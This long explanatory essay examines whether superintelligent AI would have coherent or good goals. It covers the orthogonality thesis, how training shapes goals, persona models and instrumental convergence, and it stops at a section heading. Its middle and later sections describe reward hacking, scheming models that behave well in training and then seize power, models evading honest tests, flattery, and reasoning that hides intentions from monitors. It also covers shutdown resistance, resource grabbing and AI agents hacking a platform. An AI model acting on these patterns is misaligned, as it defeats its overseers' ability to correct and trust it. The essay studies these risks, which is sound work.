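One model could produce all of these results. It might rank 500 outcomes with hardly any cycles but get a step wrong in one ladder out of 12. It might always advise against drink-driving, because a single consideration settles the question. It might still fail differently each time it spent two days on a software project, because an early choice would affect hundreds of later ones.

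On balance, the experiments suggest that more capable models are more consistent in short, clear choices, although size alone does not guarantee this. In long tasks, their remaining failures are often erratic. This is some evidence that models will not automatically become single-minded maximisers of one goal as they grow, but not evidence that more capable systems will be more chaotic overall.

### Beyond today's systems

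Extending these trends to a superintelligence is risky, partly because developers now train models directly for consistency. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes training that makes models behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of a request changes. Rewarding models for finishing long projects would also tend to make them more consistent.

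A superintelligence could also have many copies of itself plan independently and compare the results before it took an action it could not undo. This would extend ensembling to some real-world decisions. But a system that could outplan every human organisation might succeed despite a great deal of waste.

The tests also can't show what a superintelligence would do if it had a goal it had reason to hide. Measuring bias requires a known correct answer, and the preference tests rely on what models choose in imaginary situations. A system that concealed its real goal could give consistent, acceptable answers in all of these tests.

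Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, it would be a warning sign of the more frightening kind of misalignment. The two already rise together by Mazeika and colleagues' measures, and by the four that Graham and colleagues applied to the hot-mess data. How worrying this is depends on the system's goals, since consistency would make a well-intentioned system more reliable and a badly intentioned one more dangerous.

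## Whether great intelligence brings good values

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so we can't count on a mind far more intelligent than ours to have better values. "Intelligence" here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis after the perpendicular axes of a graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

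The thesis draws support from the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. They can work out by reasoning that an umbrella will keep off the rain, but the wish to stay dry has to come from somewhere else. If Hume was right, the actions of a superintelligence that knew every fact would still depend on what it wanted.

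Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as moral ones, motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or be highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might also be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post on his later book, points out that Bostrom answers some critics by appealing to final goals that are stable and overwhelming. This leaves open whether real systems would have such goals.

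A few combinations of intelligence and goals don't work. An agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* also excludes goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, including people, whom it would use without hatred because their bodies contain usable matter. Bostrom means the example to show that a goal that seems pointless to us need not make the agent pursuing it any less capable.

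A machine built to make paperclips could keep that goal however intelligent it became, although many people expect it to notice that paperclips aren't worth a planet. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines such a machine considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It judges both goals by the number of paperclips they would produce, because it has no other standard. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

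A paperclip maximiser might change its goal under pressure. In another of Häggström's scenarios, a more powerful AI captures the maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so will leave more paperclips in existence.

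The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and recognise a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something better". He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have such a fixed final goal, which critics of the thesis may deny.

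### Possible, easy to build or likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people often defend the modest claim that a superintelligence with terrible goals is possible, and then argue as if they had shown that one is likely. Those two claims need separate evidence, and so does a third claim of intermediate strength, that such a mind would be as easy to build as any other.

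There is a strong case that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises any reward signal it receives, would pursue paperclips as effectively as anything else. Nobody can build AIXI, but Armstrong imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources that has to design a smaller machine to pursue its goal in our world. Anyone who says that no capable machine could have that goal must also say that this agent would fail, and that a human society that wanted such a machine would fail even with a million years and vast resources. Both claims are hard to believe for more than a few peculiar goals.

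The evidence is mixed on how easy it would be to give a superintelligence arbitrary goals. Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system excel at almost any reward they choose, including a silly one. Some game-playing programs learned to move in endless circles because that collected the most points. But Dung leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. A system rewarded only for the output of one paperclip factory might never learn medicine or diplomacy.

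Bostrom expects simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, to be easier to build into an AI than human-like values, and he adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes that ethical behaviour would be especially hard to build in. Today's language models are first trained on human writing, which may make some goals much easier to build in than others.

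Arguments about what is possible are almost no help in judging what is likely. A forecast needs evidence about what developers will try to build and how well their methods work.

### The space of possible minds

Many people nevertheless base a forecast on the number of possible minds. The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about "the space of possible minds" in 1984. Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that this space contains every mind that has evolved on Earth, any that exist elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build.

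Human minds would occupy a small cluster in the space of possible minds. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us, but their brains were almost identical in structure, and even an expert might not be able to tell which was whose. We notice the differences between people because people are nearly the only intelligent minds we have met.

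It is easy to mistake human traits for traits of intelligence in general. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who in 2008 described old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. An alien would probably care about food, injury or its young because it had evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these.

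Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* concludes that a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one. It is therefore very bold to claim either that every superintelligence would be kind or that every one would be indifferent to us.

The forecast goes further, claiming that a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival, because only a tiny fraction of possible goals allow for it. This would follow if developers picked goals at random. But most ways of arranging bricks don't make a house, and builders still make houses. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly argues that nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with people, and that most of them will get one if it is about as easy to build as the alternatives. The comparison's weak point is that a builder can see whether the walls are straight,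 while a developer may be unable to see which goals a system has learned.

### Curiosity, boredom and empathy

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could learn without curiosity, one of the human traits that seem too useful for any intelligent mind to lack. They say a mind needs to investigate things but doesn't need to enjoy it, because it can estimate what a piece of information is worth and compare that with the effort of getting it.

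Suppose that a machine notices an odd patch of soil. Digging there would cost it 5 units of whatever it values, and there is a 1% chance of finding something worth 1,000:

Expected gain from digging: 0.01 × 1,000 − 5 = 5

The machine digs. If the chance were only 0.1%, the expected gain would be 1 − 5 = −4, and it would not dig. AIXI already explores in this way. Human curiosity seems to help most when it is hard to estimate what a discovery might be worth. But a machine could learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and set aside some time for them.

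Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way. A mind needs to try new options as long as it might find a better one, and boredom is only one way to make it do so. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might use up one galaxy testing recipes for a million years, then eat the best cheesecake over and over until the end of time. It would know that a person would find this dull, but that would give it no reason to stop.

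We also could not talk such a mind into wanting happiness by describing how good happiness feels. If you took a pill that made you care only about making tiny titanium cubes, you would be glad you had taken it and would beg not to change back. That is no reason to take it now, because you judge the offer by what you currently value. A machine that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse a pill that would make it care about happiness for the same reason.

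The same argument applies to empathy. A superintelligence would need to predict how people feel, but it could do so without caring about them, as a successful con artist does with a victim.

All this shows that a mind could work well without human drives, but a particular AI might still have them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises the possibility that a mind can't model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. It notes that, although people's moral instincts vary widely, no one is known to lack them entirely.

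### Why a better reasoner might be a better person

Philosophers have long argued that reason itself leads to morality. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a tradition going back to Immanuel Kant which holds that more rational agents better understand what is moral and are better able to act on it. Alan Gewirth argued that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

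Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can also argue that a superintelligence ought to discover moral truths, since it would discover truths in mathematics and physics that people have missed. On this view, it would also be less prone to the errors and self-deception that help people excuse cruelty. If it saw clearly that another being's pain was as real and as bad as its own, it would seem to need a reason to ignore that pain, and there might not be one.

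Dung discusses an empirical version of the argument from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a machine with high general intelligence would tend to acquire moral sensitivity, and removing that sensitivity might damage the rest of its thinking.

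### Petersen's superethical machine

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to reach a similar conclusion from premises that Bostrom already accepts. The argument begins with how hard it is to specify a goal. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts although it could never hold paper. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so a machine with a complex goal would have to work out for itself what the goal was.

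Petersen argues that a machine could learn that one final goal is better than another by judging coherence, meaning how well its beliefs, plans and possible goals fit together. People seem to reason this way when they gradually work out what they want from life. The proposal responds to the objection that any standard the machine used to compare final goals would seem to be its real final goal.

A coherent plan also has to fit the goals of one's future self. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense never minds pain that will come on a future Tuesday, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day arrives, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there.

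For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen argues that there is also no sharp line between the machine's earlier versions and the people who designed it. The machine would therefore treat its designers' purposes as evidence of its own. If they had asked for paperclips, it would realise that they wanted them to hold paper, and would make only useful ones. Because the designers' goals are linked to other people's, the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which is close to what we mean by ethical reasoning.

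Petersen puts the chance that superintelligence would automatically be "superethical" at about 30%, and concedes that his argument fails for goals simple enough to specify exactly. The most doubtful step in the argument is from understanding other people's goals to sharing them. A woman can know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a doctor and still become a painter. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objects to Kantian arguments of this type on the grounds that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

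### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) find a different fault in the usual argument for catastrophe, which they reduce to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both, but only by taking "intelligence" in a different sense in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue whatever goal one already has.

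Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I can win if I bribe my opponent" or "I can't win if someone turns me off". A machine with these thoughts is already considering the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also think "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

Häggström replies that the machine could consider that thought but might not accept it. The thought is false if "more important" means "leads to more wins". If it means "does more to reduce suffering", the machine may agree and carry on as before. Dung also distinguishes agreeing with a moral claim from being motivated by it. The thesis separates intelligence from goals but not from skill at moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world without wanting to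 act on their conclusions.

This is a good answer for a machine with one fixed final goal, but it is less convincing for a machine without one. Today's models often seem to mix several sets of preferences. Such a system might well change its values by reflecting on them, as people do, but reflection would not necessarily make it kinder. If it started with a jumble of strange drives, it might simply make them more orderly while leaving them strange.

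### If moral truths exist but leave some minds unmoved

Häggström lists three conditions that would together force a superintelligence to behave morally. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind must be able to discover them, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. Moral internalism is the view that moral judgments necessarily motivate whoever makes them.

Philosophers are divided on these points. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 0.65 × 0.41 = 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. The combination is therefore far from a consensus, though these shares of opinion are not probabilities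 that the views are true.

*The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that moral truths that motivate by themselves would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph. Dung doubts that even strong internalism would protect us. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor is only using moral words, not making sincere moral judgments. Similarly, if a superintelligence declared that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalists could conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

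If moral truths exist but don't motivate every mind, a superintelligence might understand ethics far better than any person and still do great harm. Its makers would have to give it a reason to care. They might make it care about the moral truth itself, whatever that turned out to be, but this could go badly for humanity.

Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed it would have strong reasons to convert all matter into the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. If moral truths motivated every sufficiently intelligent mind, it would do this whatever its makers wanted. Otherwise, its makers would have to choose between what was best for humanity and what was best overall. As Häggström recounts, Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people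 and other animals keep the Milky Way and the superintelligence converts the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies.

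## What goals training would leave behind

Even if a superintelligence could have almost any goal, the way developers build it makes some goals more likely than others. A modern AI's goals emerge as training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, rather than being written in by developers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superintelligence trained this way to pursue the wrong goals. Other researchers expect it to have something more like a human character, or think that strange goals would not necessarily lead to disaster.

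### Two ways to miss the target

A learned goal can differ from the intended one because the score used in training was wrong. Suppose a company wants an AI that writes working software. It can't measure "working" directly, so it runs 100 automatic tests on the AI's code and gives a point for each one passed. Two of the tests contain mistakes and reject correct code. An AI that writes correct code scores 98, but it can score 100 by also noticing the faulty tests and making its program print the output they accept, so training strengthens that habit. Researchers call the flaw in the score reward misspecification and the habit reward hacking. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about a possible future type of AI, describes an extreme case in which a system learns the value of positive human feedback so well that it forces people to provide it.

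A model can also learn the wrong goal when every answer in training is scored correctly. Suppose an assistant is trained on questions from experts, who approve of an answer only if it helps them. Helping people and winning their approval earn the same score, so the assistant could learn either goal. After its public release, a user asks it to confirm a mistaken belief about their health. An assistant that wants to help will correct them, while one that wants approval will agree. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a learned goal fits the training but fails elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this pair of goals in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book, and believe that today's models are learning to seek approval.

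Real failures can be hard to classify. The online essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* attributes flattery to the score, because companies also train models to be enjoyable to talk to. The remedy depends on the diagnosis. Correcting the tests would fix the software example, but the assistant needs training on cases where being helpful conflicts with winning approval.

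An AI may sometimes have the right goal but a false belief. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out that an AI that loses points for honest code might conclude that its developers want it to fake the answers. It would stop if they convinced it that they didn't, whereas an AI that had come to value passing tests for its own sake would keep faking them.

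### What evolution produced

Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange goals mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but the animals ended up wanting other things.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of squirrels, whose habit of hiding nuts spread because those that did it were more likely to survive the winter. A squirrel that planned how to have as many descendants as possible might do even better, since real squirrels apparently lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide. But such planning requires a brain that understands winter, food and mating, while an urge to bury nuts does not. Human taste has a similar origin. Our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, and it was easier for evolution to make sugar taste pleasant than to give them a concept of nutrition.

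These urges stop serving their original function when a creature becomes cleverer and has more options. People now use contraception and make sweeteners that supply almost no energy. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that people compete much harder for places at elite universities than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay donors. They also expect that most parents would eventually welcome a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with something that prevents disease. An AI might likewise learn to want something that accompanied kindness in training, and later invent a way to get it that does people no good.

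### Where the analogy breaks down

AI developers have much more control than natural selection did. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares them with dog breeders, who choose both the animals' environment and which behaviour to breed for. Dogs have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, makes a similar comparison with domestication, but warns that superintelligent AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger. Even tameness might not be enough, since, as the *Selective breeding* essay admits, superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with better owners.

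In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes another difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because nobody had the concept until recently. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, so later training can build on them, though the model might still understand honesty without caring about it.

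*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, another online essay, objects that evolution shaped genomes, not finished brains, while AI training adjusts the finished network directly. A genome would have to build a brain that reliably wanted one abstract thing in any environment, which may be impossible. The essay also rejects the DNA example because natural selection favours traits that get passed on, whatever molecule carries them. Children without DNA who still passed on their parents' traits would therefore count as a success.

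The essay accepts only the modest conclusion that a process that selects for one thing can produce a creature that wants another. That seems right. Evolution is an example of how training could go wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how likely this is. Experiments on trained models are better evidence.

### Four motives that could survive training

Forecasts of a trained AI's motives fall roughly into four groups. The AI might want reward itself. It might have some other long-term goal and behave well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later, which researchers call scheming. It might have a bundle of separate drives, as a squirrel does, or it might have the values its developers intended. The *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, lists several possibilities for a fictional model called Agent-3, including a desire to score highly and a desire for generally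 useful things such as knowledge and power.

Mallen and Shlegeris explain why such different forecasts can all seem plausible. According to their behavioural selection model, a motive gains influence if it causes behaviour that training strengthens. Assessing a motive means working out what an AI with that motive would do in training and whether that behaviour would preserve or strengthen the motive.

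At the software company with two faulty tests, an AI that wants reward will cheat on them to get 100 points. So will a schemer that wants paperclips in the distant future, because a low score might lead training to change its goal before it has any power. An AI with a bundle of drives might cheat too, if one of them is a liking for passing tests. An AI with the intended values writes honest code and scores 98, so training works slightly against it.

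The four motives would produce different behaviour in other situations:

| Motive | Faulty test in training | Developers openly offer a high reward for doing harm | After release, with a real chance to seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Cheats | Accepts | Probably keeps doing what would score well, but might seize control of the reward |
| Hidden long-term goal | Cheats, to protect its goal | Refuses, to avoid suspicion | Probably takes the chance |
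| Bundle of drives | Cheats, if it likes passing tests | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives; may behave much as it did in training |
| Intended values | Writes honest code and loses points | Refuses | Declines |

Three of the motives lead to the same behaviour on the faulty tests, so developers can't identify the motive from the training record. Mallen (2026), in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that the difference still matters because a model that cheats to get reward will find more creative ways to get it as it becomes more capable. A model that has merely picked up a habit of cheating on tests is unlikely to invent an unprecedented strategy. *From personas to intentions* argues that most current methods for studying models' characters do not produce evidence that could distinguish such motives.

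Testing can even make the problem worse. The open offer in the table, sometimes called an "honest test", would expose a reward-seeker but not a competent schemer, so developers who discarded every model that failed might end up selecting schemers.

### What else decides between them

A two-point advantage does not guarantee that the model will learn to cheat. Training can strengthen a trick only after the model has tried it, and Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some of the tricks that would be rewarded. Pretraining can also favour the intended values, because the model has read a great deal about honest and helpful people.

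Training might produce a schemer because a huge variety of long-term goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training. But a schemer has to keep working out how good behaviour serves its goal, which takes longer than pursuing the reward directly. The hidden goal might also fade if it never affects what the AI does in training. A bundle of habits works faster than either motive, but it gives no guidance on unfamiliar tasks. An AI with a more general motive would score better on those tasks, so training would strengthen that motive instead. However, if developers used only a few kinds of score, one drive for each might be enough.

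Mallen and Shlegeris describe scheming as the motive people usually find most frightening, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. In an online discussion of their essay, one of them suggested that a reward-seeker's desires would probably be more limited in scale and time. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes satisfying such desires when doing so takes few resources. People with enough to eat have little reason to steal food, and an AI that could easily get its reward would similarly have less reason to escape its developers' control.

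The behavioural selection model is most useful for systems not much more advanced than today's. Mallen concedes that it leaves out an AI's reflection on its own goals, which might be the main influence on them. Culture could also influence an AI's goals. People get many of their desires from other people, and AIs that share memories might change one another's goals long after training ends.

### The assistant as a character

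In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, all of Anthropic, start from what the network has already learned rather than from what training rewards, as the behavioural selection model does. They argue that pretraining leaves a network with a vast number of personas, from real people to fictional robots, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. On this view, to predict the effect of a training example, one should ask what sort of character would behave as the example shows.

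Narrow training can make a model broadly malicious, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in its new training mentioned either. On the persona model, the training is evidence about the Assistant's character. Someone who secretly sabotages a user's code is more likely to be malicious than kind, so the network adjusts the whole character to fit.

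The same explanation accounts for a remedy called inoculation prompting. When researchers used the same code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to how praising a child for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act. Training on harmless material can have a similarly broad effect. A model that researchers taught to use archaic names for birds also said the United States had 38 states, as the country did in the 19th century.

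In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) looked for the cause inside such models by breaking their activity down into separate patterns and comparing these before and after the narrow training. One pattern, which they called the "toxic persona", controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. Marks and colleagues report that the same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters, and that strengthening it makes the model behave worse while weakening it makes the model behave better. Wang et al. also restored good behaviour with only a few hundred harmless training examples. The model appears to have learned this persona in pretraining, and training on insecure code brought it out.

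Several kinds of bad character might write insecure code. If training a model on such code makes all of them more likely at once, the model might not have a single character or one stable goal.

Ordinary assistants also show traces of other characters. Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. In another experiment, researchers wrote the start of a sentence about hiding a secret goal in Claude Opus 4's reasoning, and the model completed it by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, but it is common in stories about AI takeovers.

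If the model still applies to a superintelligence, that system might have recognisably human faults, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and developers could influence it through the stories they train it on. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text produced a better-behaved assistant, while descriptions of malign AIs had the opposite effect. They warn, however, that the evidence from inside networks may make their theory look stronger than it is, because researchers may find it easier to recognise patterns that come from human text than patterns that developed later.

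### Behind the mask

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network that produces it might have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues contrast two extreme views. In the first, the network is a "masked shoggoth", named after a tentacled monster in horror fiction. It plays the friendly Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons and could one day stop. In the second, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. It works out what the Assistant would do but has no goals of its own, so anyone who fully understood the Assistant's character would know all the AI's goals.

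Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose training rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking, and the network learns to switch to a different character whenever a user loses interest. None of the characters wants to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole behaves as if it wanted to.

One experiment counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. Researchers left out the formatting that normally marks a chat when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats. Claude treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a model with only pretraining would. One might expect an alien with its own goals to show some sign of them outside conversations, but researchers typically see none.

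Another experiment suggests that the network is more than a neutral simulator. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue, rather than answer, an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. In one example, where heads meant the task it liked, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The version that had only been pretrained usually gave the two results about equal probability. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters the network simulates. Marks and colleagues do not think such results settle the matter.

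### Whether the character would last

A superintelligence might go through far more reinforcement learning than today's assistants. AlphaZero learned chess without human examples, which shows that reinforcement learning can produce a highly skilled agent with no human-like character. Enough reinforcement learning might also give a language model goals that don't belong to any character.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the character might survive later training. First, this training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has, although the evidence is mixed. Second, learning tends to reuse existing machinery, just as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A network that can already simulate countless people pursuing goals has less need to develop a separate source of goals. The second reason would be weaker for work unlike anything a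 person does, such as directly running hundreds of factories. Developers greatly expanded later training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona model becoming less useful, but they describe this as an impression, not a measurement.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more doubtful. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he warns that good character may not withstand further optimisation. A model that thinks in a generally well-meaning way can, if trained hard enough on very difficult objectives, learn to bend its thinking to justify whatever achieves them. For example, it might persuade itself that its users would want it to skip a safety check. He believes something like this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. If he is right, an AI could still sound like the Assistant after the Assistant's values had stopped guiding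 its actions.

### Goal alignment and value alignment

Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to achieve the goal people set for it, which includes working out what they want. Value alignment means that it holds broad principles and applies them sensibly when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. If a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list, a goal-aligned system would work hard to shorten it. A value-aligned system would also refuse to shorten it by dropping the patients least likely to complain, even if nobody had forbidden that. Pachocki admits that the boundary is blurry, because anyone who really cares about a request will consider the values behind it.

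Pachocki thinks value alignment is the more important part in the long term, but he finds weaknesses in both of the main ways to train for it. One is to rely on a good character from pretraining, which has the weakness described above. The other is to reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but can fail in situations that training did not cover. For instance, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training.

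Developers also need a way to check which values a model has learned. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they act. It tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports, however, that this check is becoming less reliable, because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down. GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Pachocki does not think any lab has solved the problem well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer.

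### How strange a safe mind could be

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when his essay appeared, finds it plausible that powerful AIs will have strange motives, but denies that this alone would lead to catastrophe. He reconstructs Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in three steps: training produces a complicated mix of alien drives, the world that best satisfies those drives is worthless to people, and a superintelligence could create that world.

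Carlsmith largely accepts this argument for an AI that has long-term goals for the whole world and pursues them without limit. Even a small error in those goals could be disastrous, so only an AI with exactly the right values could safely have that much freedom. But Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for something less ambitious, an AI that follows instructions and rejects any opportunity to seize power. Such an AI would be corrigible, meaning that it would let the people responsible for it correct it or switch it off.

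An AI's motives could be somewhat alien and still be safe. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI would be safe as long as the two concepts also agreed in the dangerous situations it actually met. Similarly, image-recognition programs can usually recognise a cat in an unfamiliar photograph even though they don't see cats quite as people do. A slightly wrong concept of a cat causes much more trouble when a program searches for the most cat-like image possible, because the search favours images that the concept wrongly rates as cat-like. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like recognising a cat, while redesigning the world is more like searching for the most cat-like image.

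Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that can never be satisfied. If it has 50 drives, each with an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Carlsmith answers that one such drive gives the AI a reason to seize power, but its other motives might outweigh that reason, particularly if an attempt would be difficult or require actions it was strongly averse to.

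This answer is weaker for a superintelligence than for a moderately capable AI. If there were thousands of easy ways to take over, an AI that refused to lie could choose one that involved no lies. Strengthening its aversions might not help, since an AI with an extreme horror of lying might become too cautious to be useful. A superintelligence might also constantly face situations unlike any in its training, where honesty and schmonesty would be more likely to differ. Carlsmith suggests developers could keep dangerous options out of reach while they made an AI more capable, then test it thoroughly at its new level. Testing would still be unreliable if the AI was a schemer.

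Carlsmith therefore thinks that depending on alien motives in a superintelligence is extremely dangerous, even though it might work. He hopes that less capable AIs, if they follow instructions about as reliably as today's do, can help researchers find a way to shape a superintelligence's motives more precisely.

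## Why many different goals might lead to seeking power

Developers may not know which final goal an AI acquired in training, but they might still predict some of its behaviour, because a few things, such as surviving and gaining resources, help with almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would therefore share these instrumental goals.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because these actions would help it win at chess. He described such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026),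 so they need not involve any urge or emotion.

In the standard version of the argument, from *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom claims that some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Most critics accept at least part of the premise but dispute that the conclusion follows.

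### Four goals that help with most others

Survival is the simplest case. An AI that wants only to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off. It loses that reason if it expects a replacement to fetch the coffee equally well.

An agent also has a reason to keep its goals, because it judges any change to them by the goals it already has. A paperclip maximiser might therefore understand that its developers had chosen paperclips by mistake and still resist the correction, unless accepting it would lead to more paperclips.

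Self-improvement helps because a better planner gets more of whatever it plans for. Bostrom lists both better thinking and better technology as useful subgoals for the same reason. But improvement takes time and carries risks, so an AI with a small task and a short deadline would have little reason to redesign itself.

Resources such as money, energy and computing power are useful even for modest goals. Suppose an AI has to build ten working batteries and is 99% sure that it has done so. More testing equipment could make it 99.9% sure. If it cares about nothing else, it has a reason to take the equipment, even if the gain is small and the equipment belongs to someone else. An AI that also cared about people's property or work would probably accept being 99% sure.

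In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) groups all four under "power", meaning the ability to influence what happens.

### A theorem about keeping options open

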